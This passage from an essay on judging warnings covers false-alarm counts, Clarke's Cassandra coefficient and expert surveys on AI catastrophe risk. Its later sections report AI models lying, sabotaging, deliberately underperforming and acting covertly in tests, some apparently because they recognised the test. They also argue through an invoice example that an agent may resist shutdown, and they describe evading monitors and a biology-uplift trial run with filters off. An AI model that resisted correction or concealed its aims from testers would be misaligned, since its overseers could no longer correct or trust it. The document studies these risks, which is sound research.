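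Critics think that four is far too low a count. Writing on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British campaign group, objected that under this definition a groundless scare is a false alarm only if regulators have acted on it. One such scare followed a 1998 study of 12 children, which suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell. The alliance wrongly states that Hansen and Tickner considered the question still open. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link, and they excluded the case because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. The objection still holds despite this error, because MMR is one of the clearest false alarms if the term covers any unfounded warning that people act on or widely believe.

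On that wider definition, the 11 cases in which regulators never acted could raise the total from four to as many as 15, though some of those alarms, such as the one about asbestos in hair dryers, may have been justified. If all 32 disputed cases also proved harmless, the total would be 47, more than half the list.

The category of real risks is also open to question. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study used "questionable criteria" to classify many highly uncertain risks as real. Acid rain counted as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although an official US assessment found that most forests were not known to have been damaged. A list with one verdict per case cannot show that a warning was right about a few places and exaggerated about the rest.

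Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their count cannot establish this, because nobody has counted missed warnings in the same way. It does support the narrower conclusion that a claim of false alarm needs as much checking as the original warning. The writers who compiled these cases wanted to show that governments overreact, yet Hansen and Tickner found evidence of harm in nearly a third of them.

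### Scoring the people who give warnings

Richard Clarke, who once led counter-terrorism at the White House, thinks people can recognise good warnings in advance. He and R. P. Eddy studied experts who had foreseen a disaster and been ignored, whom they call Cassandras after the prophetess of Greek myth. One was Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina, which struck in 2005.

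From such cases they built what they call the Cassandra coefficient. As Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, it has four parts:

- The warning itself. People tend to dismiss a disaster that has never happened before, or one that seems too large or outlandish to take in.
- The decision-makers. They may have other plans already, or each may think the problem is someone else's job.
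- The person warning. Clarke and Eddy look for a proven technical expert who relies on data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.
- The critics. They may have money or a reputation at stake, or reject anyone from outside their field.

Much of this describes why people ignore warnings, without showing whether the warnings are right. Officials also dismiss cranks who warn of outlandish disasters, usually correctly.

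In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, applied the coefficient to one of the book's examples, a Boston accountant's warning that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse. The fund did collapse, in 2008. McCluskey gave the accountant a high score, the decision-makers a moderate one, and the warning and the critics low ones. The method would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority, although they were true.

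This is only one trial, and McCluskey expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of his scores. But if careful readers can answer the same questions about the same case differently, an official could not rely on the result. Before Madoff's fund collapsed, many finance experts were suspicious, regulators could have checked how he claimed to make his money, his clients had little wish to doubt their returns, and no visible loss had occurred.

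McCluskey was also unimpressed by another of the book's examples, someone who correctly predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. He thinks thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with one company or another, and he ignores most of them because their true warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. The book's account of Japan's 2011 tsunami offers a better comparison. Many people had warned that the country's precautions were inadequate, and officials at one nuclear site listened and protected the plant. McCluskey could find no difference between the warning they heeded and the others, except that the person who gave it may have been more confident or louder.

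### What a filter can do with 100 warnings

Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, of which 10 are true. They apply a filter that passes 8 of the 10 true warnings and 18 of the 90 false ones. Of the 26 warnings that pass, 8 are true, or 31 per cent. The filter correctly classifies four fifths of both the true and the false warnings, but most of those it passes are false because officials received many more false warnings than true ones.

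If a precaution costs the same for every warning and fully prevents the harm, acting on all 26 warnings means paying for 26 precautions to avoid 8 losses. This saves money if each loss is more than 3.25 times (26/8) the cost of one precaution.

| Warnings | Number | True | Share true | Acting pays if the loss is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 times the cost |
| Passed by the filter | 26 | 8 | 31% | 3.25 times the cost |
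| Rejected by the filter | 74 | 2 | 2.7% | 37 times the cost |

The economist Talbot Page argued for a similar approach in 1978. According to the National Academies, he thought regulators should weigh how much harm a missed warning and a false alarm would each do, and how likely each is. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit of going ahead, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify action.

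For a catastrophe whose loss would be 100 times the cost of prevention, as in the last row of the table, officials should act even on the warnings the filter rejects, so the filter no longer helps them decide. In practice they could not afford 74 more precautions, and they would do better to look for cheap first steps such as further research or, for swine flu, a stockpile.

Nobody knows the true numbers for any real filter. If the example filter let through 45 false warnings instead of 18, only 15 per cent of the warnings that passed would be true, and the loss would have to be more than 6.6 times the cost to justify acting. Clarke and Eddy built their coefficient mainly from warnings that came true. Such cases might show how many true warnings it catches, but not how many false ones it lets through, and its value depends heavily on the number of false ones. A reader replied to Clarke's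 article that he could write a blog for every major city predicting an economic collapse, and he would be right about a few of them without deserving to be called a genius.

The other collections have different gaps. Birkland started from disasters, so he could find events that changed little, but not arguments that had succeeded without an event. Loke and AI Impacts looked mainly for people who had acted, so their cases cannot show how often warnings lead no one to act. Carl Shulman, a researcher who helped compile another list of people who had acted on long-range forecasts, cautioned in a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI* that many of his examples were famous because the forecasts had been prescient or influential. More cases chosen in these ways would not fill the gaps.

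Someone would have to record warnings when people make them, before anyone knows which are true, and check years later what happened. Clarke wants the White House to set up a National Warning Office to look for disasters that no other part of government is addressing. McCluskey thought the office cheap enough to be worth trying, though he saw little sign that it would make much difference. If the office kept a list of the warnings it rejected as well as those it passed on, it could at least find out how often it had judged them correctly.

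## How far experts agree about catastrophic risk from AI

Surveys have recorded what AI researchers expect years before anyone can know whether their warnings are true. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. Other groups have asked risk specialists and forecasters similar questions. Most respondents take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, but they disagree greatly about how likely one is.

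### The MIT panel

In late 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030.

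On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no new precautions. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with cost-effective precautions. The highest figure was for "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to deceive people, design weapons or spread without human help. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from these at 21.5 per cent without new precautions and 12 per cent with them.

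Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A computer worm that cost businesses $101 billion but killed nobody would count, so a panellist could think a catastrophe quite likely without expecting anyone to die. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have pictured different harms.

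Saeri and colleagues also did not ask experts for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it from the survey. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, but if all 18 described the same event, it would be 10 per cent. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported that the experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI.

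The way the researchers chose the panel probably raised its estimates, because people who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is serious. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 members seem to have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Members also rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks.

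The study counted the panel as agreeing when at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 per cent matched it exactly. By this standard, the panel agreed that the companies developing general-purpose AI were highly responsible for dealing with most of the risks. But the researchers did not apply the test to the chance of catastrophe, on which members differed sharply, so the figure of 21.5 per cent is an average estimate that few members may have shared.

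### What published AI researchers think

AI Impacts surveys researchers who did not choose to specialise in risk. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents AI Impacts' fourth survey, carried out in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied.

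For the main question in the 2023 survey, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The question set no deadline. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

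Because so few researchers replied, those who did may have been unusually worried. In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano responded to a critic who raised this problem about the 2023 survey. He considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as unworried ones. If that was true in 2024, the observed 51 per cent would mean that about a quarter of the invited researchers were worried. If unworried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about three quarters.

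Self-selection can produce a stronger bias. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a question similar to the one in the 2023 survey. The median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the survey. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

In another survey, researchers asked more than 4,000 of their colleagues an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. This appears to be the study by O'Donovan and colleagues that Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, criticises in *FAQ*, a defence of her own methods. She points out that its response rate was 4 per cent. Even if everyone had responded, this result and AI Impacts' could both be right, because a person can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster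 some day and still worry more about fake videos this year. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

AI Impacts collected its answers almost two years ago, and its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. In a newer but much smaller survey in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, 30.4 per cent found this very plausible, 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible and 7.8 per cent not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity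 in the long run. Because "plausible" is weaker than "likely", these answers are compatible with almost any probability.

### How much depends on the question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026. The table compares the experts' answers with those from the other two surveys.

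| Survey | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% (median) |
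| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | No deadline | 10% (median) |

A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe in the first survey but as a "major harm event" in the second. On the narrower definition of catastrophe, which requires about 800 million deaths, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. Much of the gap between 1 and 21.5 per cent arises because the higher figure includes events that kill a million people or cost $100 billion, so experts who quote the two figures may not disagree.

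But some of the disagreement is real. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The two groups are much closer on smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters put the chance of a major harm event at 70 per cent, and experts put it at 62 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether such events would escalate into something far worse.

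### Why experts disagree

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics and worriers disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments. They brought together 22 people from the two camps. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far after discussing the question at length and looking for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. Learning the answer to the best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

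The sceptics' and worriers' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the worriers 40 per cent, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. The sceptics seem to have expected the world to change slowly, and to have wanted more evidence before believing that this century would be an exception.

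The experts in the 2026 survey thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly, because society would have less time to adapt. Members of the same group who accept that reasoning can therefore give very different overall estimates if they expect different rates of progress. Researchers' forecasts of progress also depend on how they are asked. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date of 2098 for the same probability.

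Familiarity with the arguments may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them, and a single survey cannot separate these effects. Despite this split, 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

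The best-known sceptics are familiar with the arguments for catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has debated both of them about the risk for years. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans have this wish because of how they evolved. He also thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence. He thinks engineers will make more capable systems safe as they design them, much as they made jet engines reliable.

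Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but wants AI strictly regulated. In 2023 he wrote that AI doesn't have to be superhuman to be dangerous, because an unreliable system can do great harm if enough people use it. Both men can be called sceptics, but Marcus mostly rejects the claim that AI is close to surpassing human intelligence, whereas LeCun rejects the danger itself.

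Some researchers object to being asked for a number. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think the risk is a concern. That is a fair defence of the survey, but if respondents had different mechanisms in mind, or none, their answers are weaker evidence than the same numbers from people who had checked the steps that would lead to extinction.

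### What a median of 10 per cent hides

A minister who knows only the median of experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe cannot tell how far the experts agree. Suppose 11 experts all put the chance at 10 per cent. In a second group of 11, five say 0.1 per cent, one says 10 per cent and five say 90 per cent. Both groups have a median of 10 per cent, but the second has a mean of about 42 per cent. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5 per cent, everyone in the first group should support it, while the second group would split six to five in favour.

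AI Impacts' respondents look more like the second group, though less extreme. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. The published figures imply that the most worried 26 per cent gave an average answer between 27 and 60 per cent. If a precaution were worthwhile only above a 10 per cent risk, the respondents would split almost evenly on whether it was worthwhile.

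The median can also exaggerate a change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. It doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. If 49 researchers in 100 say 10 per cent or more and the next highest answers are all 5 per cent, the median is 5 per cent. If two researchers then move from 5 to 10 per cent, the median doubles. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the mean is a better guide to how much.

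Neither figure is based on past cases. An insurer can use flood records to estimate that 10 per cent of houses on a river will flood, but experts have no comparable data on whether AI will end civilisation. An expert's 10 per cent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### What scientists have said together

Joint statements avoid the problem of averaging by asking people to accept the same words. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Center kept the statement short because it thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and leaders of the main AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI.

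Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could sign the 2023 AI statement as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Biologists at Asilomar also agreed on precautions without agreeing on the danger, but the AI statement named no precautions. When these scientists and company leaders signed the statement, experts disagreed widely about the size of the risk, nobody could test the proposed mechanism as a whole, slowing down was against the companies' commercial interests, and no visible event had persuaded the doubters.

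The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, is closer to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It synthesises existing research on risks that range from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control, but it need not reflect the views of its contributors or of the governments that support it. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, so a minister can hold another government to one it approved. The AI report gives a minister a good account of the evidence, including the disputes, but does not commit other governments to its findings.

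*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers what might follow if AI systems took over AI research and each generation built a better one, faster and faster. Its co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as economists and philosophers. On Miller's account of consensus, agreement among people with such different employers and training is better evidence than agreement among campaigners. They agree at least that the possibility deserves serious work, though asking "what if" does not commit them to a probability.

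Individual researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no deadline in the statement it cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers know the technology well, but reporters quote those who speak up, so their warnings are weak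 evidence of what most researchers believe.

Researchers are also divided over what to do. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Opinion may have shifted since, but the Cybernews survey's sample is too different to measure the change. In that survey nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, while Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, puts the share who would slow or stop them at more than half. AI Impacts' respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

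## Whether a mechanism for AI catastrophe has been identified

Tim van Erven criticized AI Impacts' survey for asking how likely extinction was without asking how it would happen. People who worry about AI usually answer that humans would lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from their own, or that someone would use an AI system to kill a great many people. To count as a mechanism, each answer has to break down into steps that others can check, as the nuclear chain reaction did.

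The loss-of-control argument has five steps:

- Training gives a system goals that its developers did not intend.
- The system seeks resources or avoids correction, because this helps it reach those goals.
- It hides this from the people who test it.
- People deploy it widely, including where it could do great harm.
- When the harm becomes apparent, people cannot correct or stop it.

The misuse argument has three:

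- An AI model gives someone a skill they lacked.
- The lack of that skill was the main thing stopping them.
- Defences such as safety filters, checks on orders for DNA, and public health measures fail.

### Unintended goals

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well on many examples, rather than by writing goals into it line by line. Several different tendencies could produce the same scores.

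In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven, varying from one test question to another. They tried several training schedules but found no strong run in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

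Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Narrow training changed this activity in similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions. The activity that a test question produced before the narrow training helped to predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. These findings are early signs of an explanation, and developers might one day use them to spot the problem in advance.

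The experiments are good evidence that training can have broad, unintended effects. But the researchers chose bad examples on purpose, and the experiments showed only a tendency to give harmful answers, while the loss-of-control argument requires something closer to a goal that a system pursues for weeks.

### Avoiding correction

The case for the next step rests mainly on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 100 invoices to process, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off after 50. The agent will process 90 on average (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50). If it can prevent the shutdown, it will process all 100. An agent that aims only to process invoices therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, even though it has no wish to survive or dominate. This answers part of Yann LeCun's objection that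 intelligence does not bring a desire for power.

But developers can also train the agent to treat resistance as undesirable. If it treats resisting as worse than losing 10 invoices, it will let people switch it off. The argument therefore shows only that a capable system will have a reason to avoid correction if training leaves out a strong enough reason to accept it. Developers cannot yet be sure what training has left out.

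Experiments offer some support. According to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a summary of tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models may lie, sabotage work or deliberately underperform to pursue goals that people gave them, goals they inferred from the situation, or simple preferences they acquired in training. The researchers distinguish this behaviour from scheming, in which a model would secretly pursue harmful long-term goals. They had not yet observed scheming.

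### Concealment

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often models act covertly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13 per cent of the time and its o4-mini 8.7 per cent.

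The researchers then trained versions of both OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The rates fell to 0.4 per cent for o3 and 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. In another OpenAI test, based on realistic conversations, the same kind of training cut deception by only about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the two tests use different methods and says it does not fully understand the gap.

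One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. The researchers examined this by editing the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Covert actions became rarer when they inserted the thought that the situation might be a test, and more common when they removed such thoughts.

In an extreme case, test recognition could account for the whole measured improvement. Suppose o3 recognised no tests before the training, and the training only led it to recognise 97 per cent of them and behave well in those. Testers would then see covert actions at the original 13 per cent rate in the remaining 3 per cent of tests, or about 0.4 per cent overall, which is the figure they reported. In ordinary use the rate would still be 13 per cent. Some of the improvement is probably real, since deception also fell by more than half in the realistic conversations. OpenAI's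 admission that the improvement may be partly illusory deserves extra weight because the company had an interest in announcing that its training worked.

The tests show that models sometimes conceal things, but only under particular conditions. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the environments as "non-typical", and OpenAI said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Both statements concern models now more than a year old. If later models conceal more, tests of the earlier steps will also become less reliable, because a model that hides its goals would appear to have none.

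### Deployment and failed correction

The fourth step depends on how much control people choose to give AI systems. Banks already let algorithms trade shares without human approval of each trade, and some missiles steer themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI thought its deployed models had little opportunity to do significant harm by scheming, but it expected this to change as people gave AI systems longer and more important tasks. Observers can check this step by tracking which decisions companies and armies hand over to AI systems.

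The last step, in which a system escapes everyone's control, has the least evidence. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would need: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting attempts to shut it down. It adds that current systems may show early signs of such behaviour. But Computer Weekly reported that the report's panel judged that systems could not yet bring about a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might. That was in February 2026, before the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests.

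Researchers can test parts of this step in a sealed environment, for example by checking whether a system can evade a monitor. They cannot test whether the world would fail to stop a system, just as physicists could not test whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They also lack agreed methods for judging the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's international research agenda published in July 2026, still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as work to be done.

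### Whether a model can supply a missing skill

The misuse argument is easier to test because researchers can observe what people manage to do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease.

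For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of the participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

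Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work than with completing all three tasks, as the table shows.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
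| Success rate that outside forecasters expected for the central tasks | 27% | 12% |

The difference in cell culture could still be due to chance. But for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the stage was also higher among those with models. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

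The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The best models had already outperformed biology experts on written tests, so high scores on such tests may not mean that a model is useful to novices in practice.

Because few participants completed the central tasks, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no dangerous help. A trained biologist might gain more from a model than a beginner, because she could catch its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill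 in using them are changing.

### Whether skill is the bottleneck

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a stock list. An attacker would have to build a laboratory and obtain the materials without attracting attention. The trial did not test these steps, so it cannot show whether lack of skill is what stops people from making biological weapons.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual historical example. It had money and scientifically trained members, and in the early 1990s it tried to make chemical and biological weapons. It killed people with nerve gas, but far fewer than its leaders wanted. If the cult failed for lack of expert advice, a good enough AI model could remove that obstacle, but advice would have helped less if the problem was poor equipment or bad organisation. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop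 today, even without superintelligence.

There is little published evidence on the defences. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the safety filters turned off, so it did not test them. Nielsen argues that filters are a weak barrier because it is much easier to make a safe system unsafe than the reverse. However, an attacker would also have to get past the companies that screen DNA orders, the police, and the health agencies that respond to outbreaks. Researchers can test each defence separately, but nobody can responsibly run the whole attack.

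### Why there is no agreed calculation

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could rule out atmospheric ignition because they knew which two quantities to compare. Nobody has found an equivalent comparison for AI. The obvious substitute is to estimate the probability of each step towards catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities.

If each of the five steps towards loss of control has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 59 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is about 3 per cent, and at 25 per cent each it is 0.1 per cent. Small disagreements about each step therefore become much larger ones about the outcome. An average probability of about 26 per cent per step would produce the 0.12 per cent estimate given by the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, and about 72 per cent per step would produce the 20 per cent given by its worriers.

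Multiplying the probabilities of each step can produce an estimate that is too low or too high. Someone can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and ignoring that each step makes the next more probable. For example, a system that already hides its aims from testers is more likely to be widely deployed. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. The estimate may be too high because a list of plausible steps makes a good story, and people may rate a story as more likely when it has more detail.

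The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, disasters can arise from small failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw, rather than from a chain of events. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on this argument to distinguish linear pathways from non-linear ones, which include feedback and cascading failures. He classes chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as linear, which makes such misuse better suited to a step-by-step estimate than a gradual loss of control across a whole economy.

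Chin also thinks the literature lacks concrete accounts of how today's systems could threaten humanity, and tries to supply some. He covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. For each, he names a hazard, an event and a consequence, draws a flowchart of how one leads to the next, and compares the sequence with a historical precedent. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

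These pathway models are not meant to estimate probabilities. In finance, a risk model is usually a mathematical description with probabilities attached, but people who assess AI risk often mean a detailed scenario by the term. A flowchart of such a scenario can still help a company decide where to put a safeguard, or help a sceptic identify which arrow to dispute. But it does not show how likely any arrow is, and a flowchart for an impossible disaster could look just as complete. The Brookhaven reviewers could also list the conditions for a strangelet catastrophe, and their list was reassuring only because they had reasons from physics to reject each condition.

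### The persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen thinks it is no accident that the evidence runs out where it does. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about extinction from superintelligence, by which he means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks:

- If people can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding that route does not require superhuman intelligence.
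- A strong enough argument that extinction is coming would probably lead people to prevent it.
- The most convincing argument would be a detailed route to extinction, but publishing one might help someone follow it.

He believes these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real, and that they hinder attempts to show that AI is safe as much as attempts to show that it is dangerous. He thinks that without decisive arguments, many people settle on whatever their friends believe or whatever suits their interests.

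The problem of dangerous detail is serious, but researchers can partly avoid it. To measure whether people acquired the relevant skills, Hong and colleagues used a virus that is not known to cause disease. An advisory board that included biosecurity experts also assessed the risks of publishing the work and authorised it. Other researchers can likewise test a step on a harmless substitute, although sceptics may reasonably ask how well the result applies to the dangerous version.

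Finding a route to catastrophe that people can describe does not require superhuman intelligence, but carrying it out may require superhuman abilities. Anyone can describe a plan to search the software of every large bank for flaws in one night and exploit them all before morning. No group of people could do it, because they would be too few and too slow, but a system that could run a million copies of a skilled programmer might. People can therefore describe some dangers that depend on superhuman speed, numbers or coordination, even if they cannot describe ones that depend on ideas beyond them.

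A route that needs only human ability is not reassuring either, because a less advanced system could follow it. Routes that people can describe set a minimum for what a more capable system could do. Most steps in both arguments involve no superhuman ideas. Researchers could look for unintended goals, concealment and missing skills in the models of 2025, none of which was superintelligent.

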